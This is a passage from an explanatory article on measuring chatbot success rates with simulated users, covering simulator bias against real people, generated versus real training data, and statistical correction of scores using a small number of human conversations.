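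UserLM-2.0 has been tested only on ordinary chats, and nobody has compared chatbots' success rates with it and with people on the same tasks. Adapting a simulated user to real people doesn't guarantee a success rate closer to the one with people. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the success rate with people on τ²-bench was 61%. With a Llama model, the unadapted simulator came closer to that figure than any of the adapted ones.

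### Private logs and generated substitutes

A shop could train its own simulated customers on its chat logs, which would include people who leave out the leak. But this brings back the privacy problem. Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained on user data may repeat private information.

Old logs also reflect the chatbot the customers were talking to. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show that training goes wrong when developers label finished conversations and use the labels to control a simulated user. Suppose the shop labels some customers "frustrated", and most of them were frustrated because the old chatbot kept asking for the same order number. A simulated customer trained with that label may become frustrated with a new chatbot that asks only once.

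Training on generated chats would avoid exposing real customers, but it may not teach a model to write like them. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua compared generated and real data while developing HumanLM at Stanford. They trained one model on 10,000 generated responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning method and amount of computing. The reward measured how closely a model's response matched the meaning of the one in the data. It rose steadily on the generated responses but hardly moved on the real ones.

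They then measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set. Responses from GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to it as its own, while human responses were much less predictable and varied far more. They believe the model trained on generated data had only learned to stay within the range of text that language models already write.

Some of the difference may arise because a stranger's comment is hard to guess, which would limit the reward on real responses even for a perfect simulator. The same kind of reinforcement learning produced gains on real data in the HumanLM study, where a judge compared the points made in each response. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case and suggest that more varied prompts, or a small amount of real data as a starting point, might make generated data more useful. Their result is still a reason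 not to check a simulated user only against generated conversations, because progress there may not carry over to people.

### Why more simulated conversations don't remove a bias

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of an estimate, such as a chatbot's success rate, into two parts:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the bias (the consistent difference from the true rate), σ² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of independent conversations. A larger n shrinks the second term but leaves b² unchanged.

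In the τ-bench experiment, the agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time and with the most favourable simulated customer 77.8% of the time. If we take the human rate as the true rate, b is the difference, 14.2 points. Each conversation with a person either succeeds or fails, so σ² is 0.636 × 0.364, or about 0.23. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

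| Conversations | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 simulated | 14.8 |
| 1,000 simulated | 14.3 |
| Unlimited simulated | 14.2 |
| 12 with people | 13.9 |
| 50 with people | 6.8 |
| 100 with people | 4.8 |

Twelve independent conversations with people therefore give as accurate an estimate as any number of simulated ones. At $3 each, they would cost the refund shop $36. Twelve is far too few for the estimate to be useful, but 50 would halve the error.

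This example uses the largest overestimate among the 31 simulated customers in that experiment. Matching unlimited simulation would take about 93 people if the bias were five points, and about 580 if it were two. The calculation applies only to absolute success rates. If the bias is equal for two chatbots, it cancels out when they are compared, so more simulated conversations do help.

### Correcting the score with a few people

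The shop doesn't have to choose between people and simulation. It can run a large simulated test, have people repeat a random selection of the tasks, and use those tasks to measure the bias. The corrected estimate is

Ĥ = S̄ + (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − sᵢ)

S̄ is the success rate in the large simulated run. For each of the n matched tasks, hᵢ is 1 if the chatbot succeeds with a person and 0 if it fails, and sᵢ is the result of a simulated conversation on the same task. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots, combining a few trials run both in the real world and in simulation with many more run only in simulation.

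Suppose the refund chatbot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated conversations. On 50 other tasks, each tried with both a simulated customer and a real person, it succeeds with 41 of the simulated customers and 33 of the people. The success rate with people is 16 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 64%. Averaged over many such samples, the estimate equals the true success rate with people, no matter how unrealistic the simulated customers are.

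Being right on average doesn't make it precise. Its variance is

Var(Ĥ) = σₛ²/N + Var(h − s)/n

Here N is the number of conversations in the large simulated run and σₛ² is the variance of one simulated result. The first term is negligible when N is large. The second depends on whether people and simulated customers succeed on the same tasks. Suppose that, of the 50 matched tasks, both succeed on 30, only the simulated customer succeeds on 11, only the person succeeds on three, and both fail on six. The typical error of the corrected estimate is then 7.2 points. The human result alone, 33 out of 50 or 66%, has a smaller typical error of 6.7 points.

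For a large simulated run, the correction saves human effort only if

ρ > σₛ / (2σₕ)

where σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them on the same task. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. In the refund example it is 0.32 and would have to exceed 0.41.

The shop can avoid this loss by giving the simulation less weight:

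Ĥ = h̄ + λ · (S̄ − s̄)

Here h̄ and s̄ are the human and simulated success rates on the matched tasks. With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human result alone. The best λ for the refund example is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 65% and a typical error of 6.4 points. That is about as precise as using 55 people and no simulation, so the 1,000 simulated conversations improve precision about as much as adding five people would.

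With the best weight and a very large simulated run, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The table shows how many people would give the same precision as 100 people without simulation, assuming equal standard deviations.

| Correlation between human and simulated results | People needed with λ = 1 | People needed with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
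| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The shop has to estimate λ from the same few human conversations, and a poor estimate can cancel a small gain. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) makes the same point about simulated experiments, where the method improves the results only if the human sample is large enough.

### How many people the correction can save

Even a perfect simulator may not achieve a high correlation, because real people get different results on the same task. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two people doing the same task would then get different results a third of the time, which is close to the 35% that Dou and colleagues found in maths tutoring. If simulated customers had the same chance of success as people on every task, one simulated conversation per task would have a correlation of only 0.33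 with one human conversation, and the shop would still need 89 people instead of 100. Averaging many simulated conversations on each task would raise the correlation to 0.58 and reduce the number of people needed to 67. The number would fall further if nearly everybody succeeded on some tasks and nearly everybody failed on the others.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a related limit for judge models. They considered a tester who has a few correct grades from people and any number of grades from a judge. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades, its grades can at most halve the number of human grades needed. This holds for every method that gives the right score on average.

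The limit arises because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. If the judge misses 50 of the chatbot's mistakes and marks 50 correct answers as wrong, only half of the answers it marks as wrong are wrong. The correlation between its grades and the correct ones is 0.44, so using it reduces the number of human grades needed by about 20%, even though it is right 90% of the time.

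The savings Dorner and colleagues calculated from real test results were usually smaller than the limit, and clearly exceeded it only when strong models graded a much weaker one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the human work to a quarter at best, so the limit is less strict where grading is much easier than the task.

The same mathematics applies to simulated users, because it covers any proxy for a correct score. Here the correct score is whether the chatbot succeeds with a person, and the proxy is whether it succeeds with a simulated user on the same task. Simulated users cannot save more than half of the human conversations if the two outcomes agree on at least 50% of tasks but the agreement rate is no higher than the chatbot's success rate with people. For a chatbot that succeeds with 90% of people, the outcomes would have to agree on more than 90%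 of tasks before the saving could exceed half.

For weaker chatbots, the condition often fails. In the refund example, the outcomes agree on 72% of the matched tasks and the chatbot succeeds with 66% of people, so the theorem sets no limit. The saving is still only about 10% because the correlation is low. A tester should therefore calculate the correlation from a pilot study rather than rely on the factor of two.

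A judge may be a poor stand-in for a person because the model it grades is more capable than it is. A simulated user mainly has to behave like a person, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better at that. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o played a user worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on four of six measures. A judge also grades the same reply a person would, whereas a simulated user has its own conversation, so chance adds to the disagreement.

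### Dividing up the human conversations

A shop with few human conversations can use them to train its simulated customers or to correct the score. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines this choice for simulated survey answers and finds that even a few human responses can reduce bias when researchers use them for correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), also about surveys, describes better prompts, further training and correction as complementary. Conversations add a difficulty because the simulated customer's messages also change what the chatbot writes.

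The shop should use different conversations to train the simulated customer and to measure its bias. A simulated customer trained on 50 human conversations will probably match those 50 better than any others, so measuring its bias on them would give too low a figure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends separate sets for improving and checking a simulator, with the checking set containing easy and hard tasks from every subject area. If the shop deliberately includes more hard tasks than its customers bring, it has to weight the results to restore the real proportions.

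The correction also applies only to the chatbot that the people used. If a new version asks about faults more often, it may help real customers more than simulated ones, who already mention the leak readily. The old correction would then be too large. Measuring the bias again with 50 people would cost the shop $150 per version.
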